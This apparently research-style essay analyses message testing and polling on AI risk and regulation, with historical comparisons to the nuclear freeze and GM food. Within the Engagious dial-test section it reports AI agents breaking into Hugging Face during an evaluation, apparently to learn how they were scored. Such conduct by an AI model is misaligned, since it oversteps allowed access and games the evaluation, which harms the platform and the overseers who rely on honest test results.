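The estimated effects were larger when the same people answered repeatedly, perhaps because being asked again prompts them to change their answer. Both methods identified the argument about access to drugs as very powerful. The results differed for D.C. statehood, where both arguments looked equally strong with repeated questions, but their effects in the standard experiment were small enough to be due to chance. McDonald and Hanmer did not test MaxDiff, but their results similarly suggest that cheap tests can identify a very strong message and are less reliable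 for choosing between messages of middling strength.

A message that ranks low can still have an effect. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, for example, extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Noah Wilson describes a pilot study in which people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The study had no comparison group, so these figures are weak evidence of persuasion, but they give no sign that the subject puts most readers off.

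A British survey produced nearly the opposite ranking. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) asked 2,004 adults to choose the most important drawback of AI. The most common choice, at 24%, was that AI is developing faster than regulation and may do "large-scale or irreversible harm in ways we cannot predict". Fraud and abuse came second with 22%, and the loss of middle-income jobs third with 15%. The countries and questions differed, and people can worry about a danger without being ready to act on it. The wording may also matter, because irreversible harm is easier to believe in than the end of humanity. If so, Seismic's result is stronger evidence against talking about extinction than against talking about catastrophe.

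### The case for keeping the extinction message

ControlAI, a campaign group active in Britain, North America and Germany, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with the line "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war" and gives a reason for telling the public: "Common knowledge about the threat posed by superintelligent AI is essential to prevent it." Andrea Miotti, the group's founder, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public". On this view, a lack of interest in extinction is a reason to talk about it more.

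The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, made a related argument in its 2024 communications strategy. MIRI thinks lawmakers will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that building misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. A milder message might win more support, but for laws that MIRI considers too weak.

ControlAI reports that more than 125 British lawmakers and more than 30 Canadian ones support its campaign, and partly credits thousands of messages from the public. MaxDiff tests don't measure this kind of political result. However, the group has also briefed more than 400 lawmakers, and a briefing allows time for arguments and questions, which a slogan doesn't. The number of supporters therefore can't show how much the extinction message contributed, or whether a different message would have done better.

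Trippenbach and colleagues believe that campaigns about everyday harms can also reduce catastrophic risk. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to mandatory safety tests and audits, which regulators could later use against larger dangers. The researchers admit that such a campaign might achieve only age limits for chatbots. Even the tests and audits they hope for would fall well short of a ban on superintelligence.

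The dispute is therefore partly about policy. A group that wants audits and liability can make its whole case by talking about jobs and children, but a group that wants nobody to build superintelligence has to explain at some point what would happen if somebody did. Message tests could help that group decide when and how to explain this, but not which policy to support.

### What people like while they listen

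In a dial test, people turn a dial or move a slider to show how much they approve of a message as they hear it. Unlike a single rating at the end, this shows researchers which sentences people liked.

Diffusion's *UK Compass* includes an unusually large dial test, from a late-2025 survey with an effective sample of 2,774 UK adults. Each person heard five recorded messages in random order and rated how persuasive they were on a slider from 0 to 100. The slider started at 50, and people had to move it at least once every two seconds. They rated each message again after it ended. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a summary of the project, names the Minderoo Foundation as a partner. Diffusion recommends an independent regulator that can investigate, audit and halt AI systems.

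Whether a warning or a hopeful message scored lowest depended on when people gave their rating. The warning, about preventing runaway risks and keeping AI under human control, did worst while people listened. After ten seconds it stood at 53.9, while the other four messages were between 61 and 63, and it finished lowest at 66.1. The hopeful message, about innovation and growth, had the best start. Once people had time to think, it fell to last place with 67.1, and the warning recovered. Among the group that Diffusion calls Alarmed Populists, about a fifth of the public, the warning scored 77 and the hopeful message 61.

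A low slider reading can also be hard to interpret. When a message about workers' rights described corporations replacing British workers with AI, the slider fell below 50 in two of Diffusion's six groups. Diffusion concludes that people disliked the prospect rather than the message. That is plausible, but people who heard the warning about runaway AI may have lowered the slider for the same reason.

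Messages about protecting artists' copyright (75.4) and creating an independent regulator (72.7) received the highest ratings after reflection. Diffusion attributes their success to naming who is responsible, what harm they cause and what should happen. That is reasonable advice, but each of the five messages covered a different subject, so the test can't show whether the structure or the subject made the difference.

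Diffusion also held focus groups in April 2026, where some participants rejected the idea that people could lose control of AI. One called it scaremongering, and another said you could simply pull the plug. A few months later, campaigners could cite a real incident.

#### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The research firm Engagious happened to be running dial tests on AI risk that summer. It held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and a second round on 13 and 20 August.

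According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that earlier groups had dismissed as conjecture now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

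The second script began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to the break-in, future catastrophes and finally government action. In this order, each step makes the next easier to believe. The break-in also provided a concrete example of the danger of losing control, which Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages lack.

Engagious calls the effect sizable, but the tests can't show how much of it came from the incident. The groups were small, and participants weren't randomly assigned to a script. In the new script, Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, with the more successful claim that AI is dehumanising. It also added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, which may have made the danger easier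 to imagine.

METR found that the agents' main motive in the incident seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. A listener could accept the incident as evidence that AI agents can escape from a test and still doubt that they will kill everyone.

Participants also supported regulation without hearing about the break-in. In the first round, they backed all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Because support was already so high, the incident could not have raised it much, though it might still have made the issue feel more urgent. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently.

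### Testing the case for AI

Engagious also tested an optimistic script against the case for safety rules, and the script did poorly. Participants did not believe its promises about health, food production and the economy, or its claim that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. The published summary names no client, but it presents the research as a search for a convincing case for safety rules. Engagious may therefore not have written the strongest script for the other side.

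Teneo, which advises companies on communication, had the opposite interest. Its report is meant to help the technology sector win support for AI. In early 2026, it used a randomised control design to test several arguments for AI on the same 2,004 British adults. Only the argument that AI could improve public services clearly changed opinion, raising support for AI from 45% to 56%. The promised improvements were modest, such as shorter waiting times in the National Health Service.

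If Teneo split its sample evenly between a control group and six arguments, each group had about 286 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups was about 8 points. The 11-point rise is outside that margin, but it is probably somewhat exaggerated because it was the largest of several results. The other arguments could have had real effects of 4 or 5 points that the test was too small to detect. Someone who wants AI in hospitals may also want strict rules for it, so a rise in support for AI doesn't necessarily mean that support for regulation fell.

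The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, opposes federal laws that would stop states from regulating AI. Its report *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and showed them quotations without naming the speakers. Pope Leo XIV's call for developers to build AI with moral discernment won the most agreement, at 60%. For Sam Altman's statement about scientific progress, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. For the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed. The survey measured agreement with the statements, but not whether reading them changed anyone's mind. As in Teneo's result, practical benefits appealed to more people than grand claims.

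The best-funded American opponents of strict rules rely on other arguments. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reports that the political fund Leading the Future and its affiliate, Build American AI, want Congress to pass a national framework for AI and are promoting its economic benefits to voters. The fund's leaders also argue that rapid development and light regulation are crucial in the race against China, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

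The public tests give mixed evidence on the argument about China. In the survey by Toscano and Stone, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed with a statement by David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, about cutting red tape to help American companies win. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that China would not limit itself if the United States did, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. A campaign for a treaty could therefore appeal to the same worry.

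Diffusion tested a related appeal by randomly varying whether a question about AI mentioned dependence on the United States, competition with China or neither. Mentioning dependence on the United States produced a gain of 10 points, while mentioning competition with China produced a gain of 2. Diffusion had asked the same people about these policies before, which may have exaggerated both gains, as in McDonald and Hanmer's study. The 8-point gap between the versions is more trustworthy because Diffusion assigned them at random. An appeal to independence from American technology would not work in the United States.

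Blue Rose Research has the largest collection of randomised tests, but it measures support for a party. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines its survey experiments on more than 1,000 short videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos that took a populist line on AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. One example warns that AI will eliminate most jobs, blames corporations and billionaires, and promises new jobs, healthcare and housing to workers who lose out. Because it combines a threat with a detailed remedy, its effect can't be attributed to fear of unemployment alone. The success of such videos could also make it harder for campaigns to win support for rules from both parties. If Democrats adopt AI as a campaign issue to win votes, Republican voters may come to see strict rules as a Democratic cause.

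## Opinion polls on AI and the wording of their questions

A slogan can win over only people who don't already agree with it. By late 2026 most Americans wanted stricter AI rules, so a campaign for regulation in general had fairly few people left to persuade. A campaign for a ban or a pause had a much larger group to persuade, although some polls make that group look smaller than it was.

### Where opinion starts

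The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 US adults in February and March of that year. 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said it had done too much. 77% of Democrats said "too little", compared with 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. Even among the few people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% said "too little".

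To raise the 65% by 4 percentage points, a slogan would have to convert 4 of the other 35 people in every 100, or about one in nine. Those people are more often Republican and more optimistic about AI than the average American, so a message that appeals to existing supporters may not persuade them.

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that in a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults in October, 76% said "too little", including 68% of Republicans. If the 76% figure is right, the same 4-point gain would mean converting one in six of the remaining 24%. But the two surveys don't prove that opinion moved by 11 points, because the universities used different panels of respondents.

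Repeated polls by one organisation are better evidence of a trend. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up six points from December 2025. Views of AI itself became more negative earlier. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a figure of 53% for September, although AI agents had broken into Hugging Face between the two polls.

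Neither party has a clear lead on AI yet. In a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Answers did divide by party when a question named politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump, and 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey, but it suggests how quickly opinion could divide if well-known politicians took opposite sides.

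### The same ban at 63% and 21%

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters that asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%.

| Question | Support for oversight | Other option, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
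| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release: support or oppose | 71% | 13% |
| A formal review process before release: support or oppose | 65% | 19% |
| National-security testing by the federal government: support or oppose | 59% | 23% |

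The institute describes its research as independent, but it promotes regulation. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), a press release about an earlier survey, quotes an AI Policy Network official as saying "we need AI legislation now". A sponsor's views can affect which questions it asks and how it describes the options, though they don't make its numbers false. In the question that produced 78%, the standards would stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control, while the alternative left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. An opponent of regulation would probably have mentioned delayed medicines or the cost to small companies.

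The 19-point range also overstates the effect of wording, since the eight questions were about different proposals and someone may really prefer safety testing to national-security testing. Two other comparisons in the survey come closer to isolating the effect of how a question is set up, because the proposal stayed much the same while the alternative changed.

Support for two proposed bans depended on the alternative offered. The first was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe. It was chosen by 63% of respondents when the alternative was no regulation, but by 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. Support for the second, a ban on local data centres, fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI rules to data centres with safeguards. Many people who choose a ban apparently do so to avoid having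 no rules at all.

The answers a poll offers matter for "Pause AI", because support for a pause probably looks higher when people cannot choose a slowdown instead. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, did not mention slowing down and found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll offered four views on the pace of development, and 30% of people wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. The polls were 11 months apart and used different words, so the choice of answers may not explain the whole difference.

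Answers about who should be in charge of AI depend just as much on the wording. In the survey by the AI Policy Institute, 62% preferred government-led standards to company-led ones. When Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) asked 2,840 voters who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, 43% named the companies, 28% the government and 26% an independent body. These answers are compatible, since someone can hold companies responsible for safety and still want the government to set the standards. A campaigner who quoted only one of the polls would mislead people.

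Many people also doubt that the government can regulate AI properly. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* puts the share at 63% of registered voters, which has hardly changed since 2023. In the terms of fear-appeal research, these voters may want rules but doubt that this response would work.

#### Why agree/disagree questions inflate support

The highest figures in the June survey came from three agree-or-disagree statements. Among respondents, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. A further statement, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, had 82% agreement.

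Some people will agree with almost any statement, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. Agreeing feels polite. It also takes less effort, because a statement brings to mind reasons why it might be true, and someone in a hurry may stop there. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe an experiment on the causes of crime. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions, and about 57% of another group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Nobody can consistently believe both. If the groups were alike, at least

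60% + 57% − 100% = 17%

of people would have agreed with whichever statement they heard.

Acquiescence can't explain all the support for an off switch. Even if 17 of the 86 points came from people who agree with everything, 69% would remain. But the 86% figure doesn't show that an off switch is more popular than mandatory standards, which 78% chose over a stated alternative. The off-switch statement mentioned neither a cost nor how the switch would work, so there was little to object to. The statement about Congress made two claims, and people who accepted only one couldn't say so.

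### What people choose when they can't have everything

Poll questions that ask about each goal separately let people support all of them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also wanted the government to limit environmental harm and to help the economy grow. A legislator who must trade one goal against another learns little from such answers.

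Mentioning a policy's drawback in a poll question tests support only if respondents see it as a drawback. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% support requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But 77% of the same respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, so for most of them slower development was a benefit.

Losing ground to China is a more serious test, because voters do care about it. In a March 2025 survey by Change Research, a majority wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow down China's progress. But a majority also preferred stricter rules at home, even if they made American companies less competitive. The firm's April 2026 survey gave the same result. Republicans were less favourable than other voters, but more of them chose the rules than opposed them. In another poll, described in *Fox News Poll* (Balara,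 2025), 8 in 10 voters chose careful development to manage risks and 2 in 10 chose rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

These questions present a single trade-off in a single wording, whereas a conjoint experiment presents many trade-offs. Researchers describe each option as a bundle of features, vary the features at random and work out from people's choices how much each feature matters. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg describe a conjoint experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

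Their respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either the government or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally, which makes eight possible proposals. Ruth, the invented baker, might have to choose between national government rules that favour safety and international government rules that favour innovation. If she picks the national rules, we can't tell from that answer alone whether she did so for safety or because they were national. But over thousands of random pairs, the other features balance out. If safety made no difference, people would choose the proposals that favour it 50% of the time.

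They chose them more often than that. The gap between safety and innovation was 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% against 44%. This understates how often safety wins a direct contest, because some pairs contained two proposals with the same aim. If each proposal was equally likely to favour safety or innovation, half of the safety proposals faced another safety proposal and won 50% of the time on average. Their success rate against innovation, *p*, then follows from

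(0.5 × 50%) + (0.5 × *p*) = 56%, so *p* = 62%.

A preference of about 62 to 38 is clear, but far smaller than the 78 to 8 that the AI Policy Institute found for standards over no regulation. Part of the reason is that every proposal in the conjoint was a form of regulation, so respondents could pass over safety and still get rules. Respondents who clicked at random would also have pulled the result toward 50%. The gaps on the other two features were only about 3 points each, and results varied by country.

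| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety, less strongly | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
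| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |

The last column is discouraging for campaigns that want a treaty, since the United States and China lead in AI and their publics were the only two that did not prefer international rules. Approval questions can miss this lack of preference. In the June survey by the AI Policy Institute, 55% of American voters supported international coordination and 26% opposed it. Many Americans seem willing to accept international rules without preferring them to national ones.

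People also rated each proposal separately from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of 4. The choices are more informative than these ratings, which alone might suggest that the public wants safety and innovation, governments and companies, all at once. But the choices are limited too, because the proposals had no price, party label or famous opponents, all of which a real bill would acquire.

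### How much people care

People can want stricter rules without caring whether they pass. Gallup (2026) asks Americans by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and offers no list of answers. Gallup doesn't report AI separately. Less than half a percent named the closest category, "advancement of computers/technology", in six of the first seven months of 2026, and 1% named it in the other. In July, 28% named the government and 11% named inflation or the high cost of living.

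Navigator Research makes AI easier to choose by including it in a list of issues and asking people to pick the five that the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% picked AI. The share was 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue on the list that year. By then, AI was about level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

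The salience of AI has risen faster than support for regulation, but from a very low level. If people picked five issues at random from a list of 20, they would choose each one 25% of the time. On the day of the November midterm elections, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

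These rankings probably miss some concern about AI. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. If Gallup polled him, he might say "jobs", which Gallup would count as an economic problem. A campaign about AI and employment could draw on that concern even if hardly anyone names AI as a problem.

#### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

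In May 2023, many leading researchers signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety calling for the danger of AI wiping out humanity to be a global priority, alongside similar dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. In that sample, 31% disagreed.

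Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems were more important, most often climate change or those named in the statement. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". This objection was more common among younger people (43%) than older ones (28%). Another 23% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, though some of them worried about other harms, and 22% thought the danger was too remote. One person in this last group said that they couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. Smaller groups said that humans would always control AI (9%) or stressed its benefits (9%).

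The most common objection, given by about 11% of everyone surveyed (36% of 31%), was that other problems mattered more. Only about 7% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction. The statement invited the first objection by comparing AI with nuclear war, so different wording might have changed which objection was more common. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" makes no such comparison, but it states the outcome with more certainty, which could provoke more disbelief.

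The objection that AI is too primitive has probably weakened since 2023. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. However, people can be somewhat concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

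### Attitudes or salience?

For regulation in general, the larger gap is between how many Americans support it and how many consider it a priority. Between 65% and 76% want the government to do more, and most still choose stricter rules when the alternative is a lead over China. But only 21% put AI among their top five priorities, and 1% or fewer name technology as the country's main problem. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because people can approve of any number of policies but can pick only five priorities. Still, 61% picked inflation from the same list, so an issue can score far above 21% despite that limit.

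A campaign for a pause or a ban would also have to change many people's attitudes. Only 30% of Americans chose to stop AI development when they could also choose to slow it down, and only 21% of voters preferred a ban to mandatory standards. Many of the people the campaign would need to persuade already want AI regulated, and making them care more about AI might only increase the pressure for standards.

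## What happened to opinion during real campaigns

Between December 2025 and October 2026, the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI rose by six points in Navigator Research's polls. During those ten months, more than 40 organisations published a joint declaration, AI agents broke into a technology company, online video creators backed a petition and the White House gave AI a new official name. The polls alone can't show how much any of these events contributed to the rise. Campaigns also tend to start when an issue is already in the news, so opinion may move after a launch even if hardly anyone has seen the slogan.

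A comparison between places can remove some of this confusion. Suppose that a campaign puts its slogan on billboards in Columbus but not in Cincinnati, and that pollsters survey 1,000 people in each city before and after. Support for licensing advanced AI rises from 60% to 66% in Columbus and from 60% to 65% in Cincinnati. The estimated effect of the billboards is

(66 − 60) − (65 − 60) = 1 percentage point.

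Someone who looked only at Columbus would credit the slogan with all 6 points. Even the comparison with Cincinnati has a margin of error of about 6 points, because it combines four polls, and it fails if people in Cincinnati see the slogan on the news. Most campaigns don't attempt such a comparison, so their histories are much weaker evidence of what caused a change in opinion than field experiments on advertising.

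### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979, the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg spoke to peace groups that wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. She urged them to demand that the Soviet Union stop too. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she predicted that if they did, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". Her proposal led to the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

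Forsberg was right about public opinion. Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* and concluded that the typical American supported a mutual freeze but not a unilateral one, and that this support had been stable since 1945. "Freeze" was a good word, but Forsberg had also changed the demand to one that most people already accepted.

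The campaign grew quickly. In June 1982, nearly a million people attended its rally in New York, and it delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations. That autumn, about a third of the American electorate could vote on a freeze resolution, and it passed in nine of the ten states that voted on it. The Reagan administration sent officials around the country to speak against the freeze, and President Reagan told reporters that "foreign agents" had helped start the movement.

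Yet opinion hardly moved. Wittner reports that support averaged 72% in five polls from 1983, with 20% opposed, and that six polls from 1982 gave almost the same result. Either both sides persuaded few people or their effects cancelled out. The campaign was already two years old when these polls began, so we can't use them to judge its early effect. But if support was as stable as Fiske found, the campaign's main achievement was getting existing supporters to vote, march and sign petitions.

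The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* attributes the growth of support for a freeze partly to the proposal's simple, direct language, which also attracted the campaign's first donor. It also cites anxiety about relations with the Soviet Union, and the administration's talk of surviving a nuclear war, large defence budget and slow start on arms control talks. One official had said that people could survive by digging a hole and covering it with doors and dirt, "if there are enough shovels to go around". It would be hard to separate the appeal of the word "freeze" from the alarm that such remarks caused.

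The simple wording also hid disagreements. Members of Congress could back a general freeze resolution and still vote for the MX, a new nuclear missile. When the House of Representatives passed a resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. In December the campaign decided to ask Congress to cut off money for testing and deploying new missiles if the Soviet Union also stopped. Members could no longer support both the freeze and the MX, and the campaign lost some of its allies. "Pause AI" could lose allies in the same way when legislators have to decide which training runs to stop.

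Historians still disagree about whether the Freeze succeeded. The Senate rejected it, Reagan won re-election in 1984 and the movement faded as media coverage fell. But Wittner considers it a success because it pressed Reagan to soften his language and seek agreements. In April 1982, weeks after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The timing makes some influence plausible. The later arms agreements are harder to credit to the campaign because they also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. Wittner replies that Gorbachev met Western activists and adopted some of their ideas. A campaign may influence leaders by showing them that many voters care, even if it doesn't change public attitudes.

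### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri during and after a nuclear war. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how Freeze groups obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties, hoping the film would win support for their cause. Conservatives feared it would cause hysteria. A film is far longer and more vivid than a slogan, so *The Day After* should have had a better chance of changing minds.

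Fiske cites 14 papers that found the film had no effect on people's preferences about nuclear weapons, whether researchers asked minutes, days or months after the broadcast. In one of them, the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that people thought about nuclear war more after the film, especially people with less education and those who had read about the film or discussed it. People also became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own chances of survival after a nuclear war, but their opinions on arms control and defence spending stayed the same.

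Support probably had little room to rise, because more than 70% of Americans already favored a mutual freeze. Fiske also points out that the film didn't deal with policy or with what citizens could achieve, so viewers learned more about the harm but not how to prevent it.

Secretary of State George Shultz answered the film on the same network straight after the broadcast, arguing that the United States kept nuclear weapons to make sure that nobody used them. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) surveyed random national samples by telephone before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast, and found that the film helped Reagan. Shultz's appearance may help to explain this surprising result. Opponents could answer a warning about superintelligence in a similar way, since someone who accepts the danger could conclude that their own country should build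 it first.

#### Why non-viewers changed too

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* and again afterwards. In *Fallout From The Day After*, they argued that polls about government policy had missed much of the film's impact. Afterwards, nuclear war was more salient, and people were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities. Many of the changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who hadn't watched.

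The publicity around the film probably caused part of this. Magazines ran cover stories, psychiatrists warned against watching alone, and teachers worried about children. If researchers had only compared viewers with non-viewers, they would have missed any effect that reached both groups. But without a group that had heard nothing about the film, they couldn't rule out other news as a cause. In September the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, and the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe.

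According to Fiske, the increase in salience faded after several weeks. Schofield and Pavelchak reported that people felt less able to make a difference after the film, even though they were more likely to say they would act. Fiske's earlier review found essentially no effect on this sense of efficacy. If efficacy did fall, the result is harder to explain, because the extended parallel process model would predict less willingness to act. People may have wanted to do something without believing it would help, or they may have given the answer that seemed responsible.

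Viewers did less than they had intended. Some called antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information. The television network reported about 1,000 calls, or roughly one for every 100,000 viewers. Counsellors who had prepared for many distressed callers received few calls.

Powell notes in a master's thesis that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film appeared. People who started a campaign in 1983 and looked only at opinion in the following year could have concluded that their campaign had calmed the public.

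### "Frankenfood" and the British press

Genetically modified (GM) food is a better comparison than nuclear war for AI as a promising technology. Nuclear war frightened people from the start, whereas the British public began with a fairly good opinion of GM food and turned against it by the end of 1999. GM food also has a famous hostile name, "Frankenfood", which Paul Lewis, an American professor of English, coined in a letter to the *New York Times* in 1992. Opponents of nuclear power had an even better-known phrase, "Nuclear power? No thanks", which spread from Denmark on badges with a smiling sun. Both phrases became famous, but that isn't evidence that they persuaded people.

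The change in British opinion on GM food is documented in detail. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a report for the British Parliament, analysed press and broadcast coverage during the first half of 1999. Two supermarket chains had introduced GM tomato paste in 1995 and 1996 with little trouble. In February 1999, GM food dominated the front pages after 22 scientists published a letter about the researcher Arpad Pusztai, who had claimed that GM potatoes harmed rats. The *Daily Mail* and the *Independent on Sunday* had just launched campaigns for a moratorium. When Prime Minister Tony Blair defended GM food, the *Mirror* called him "The Prime Monster" and accused him of eating "Frankenstein Food".

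The name "Frankenfood" may not have been what turned people against GM food, because it was already seven years old and a lot else had happened. In 1996 the government had announced that cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", were the likely source of a fatal brain disease in humans, which damaged trust in official assurances about food. The same year, American soya arrived in Europe with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not easily avoid GM soya. The frozen food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, months before the headlines.

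Durant and Lindsey found that 25% of articles on GM food mentioned BSE or a related term in January 1999, compared with 13% over the whole period. They take this as strong confirmation that the BSE crisis helped to cause the debate. The figures show that journalists connected the two subjects, but not that readers would have accepted GM food if BSE had never happened. Newspapers also choose stories that match their readers' existing worries, so coverage and opinion can influence each other.

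The more neutral name also spread. In early January, no article in the study used the abbreviation "GM" alone. By the end of May, almost half did, and in June it entered the *Oxford English Dictionary*. Opinion turned against GM food while a bland abbreviation was becoming its everyday name. A technology can clearly become unpopular under a dull name, though "Frankenstein" may still have had an effect.

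#### Risks that faded and benefits that didn't return

Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The media and genetically modified foods*, measured British attitudes before, during and after the surge in coverage. People saw more risk as reports increased and less as they declined. Their view of the benefits seemed to worsen permanently. Trust in the institutions that regulate food did not change.

The expectancy-value model shows why this matters. Suppose that someone gives equal weight to benefits and risks, and starts with values of +3 for benefits and −1 for risks. During the scare these become +1 and −3, and afterwards the risk returns to −1 but the benefit stays at +1. The person's attitude goes from

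(3 × 0.5) + (−1 × 0.5) = 1

to −1, then recovers only to 0. These numbers are invented, but they show how a short scare could leave a lasting mark on opinion even after the fear has gone. AI may be less vulnerable, because many people use it and can judge its benefits for themselves, while few British shoppers could see what they gained from GM soya.

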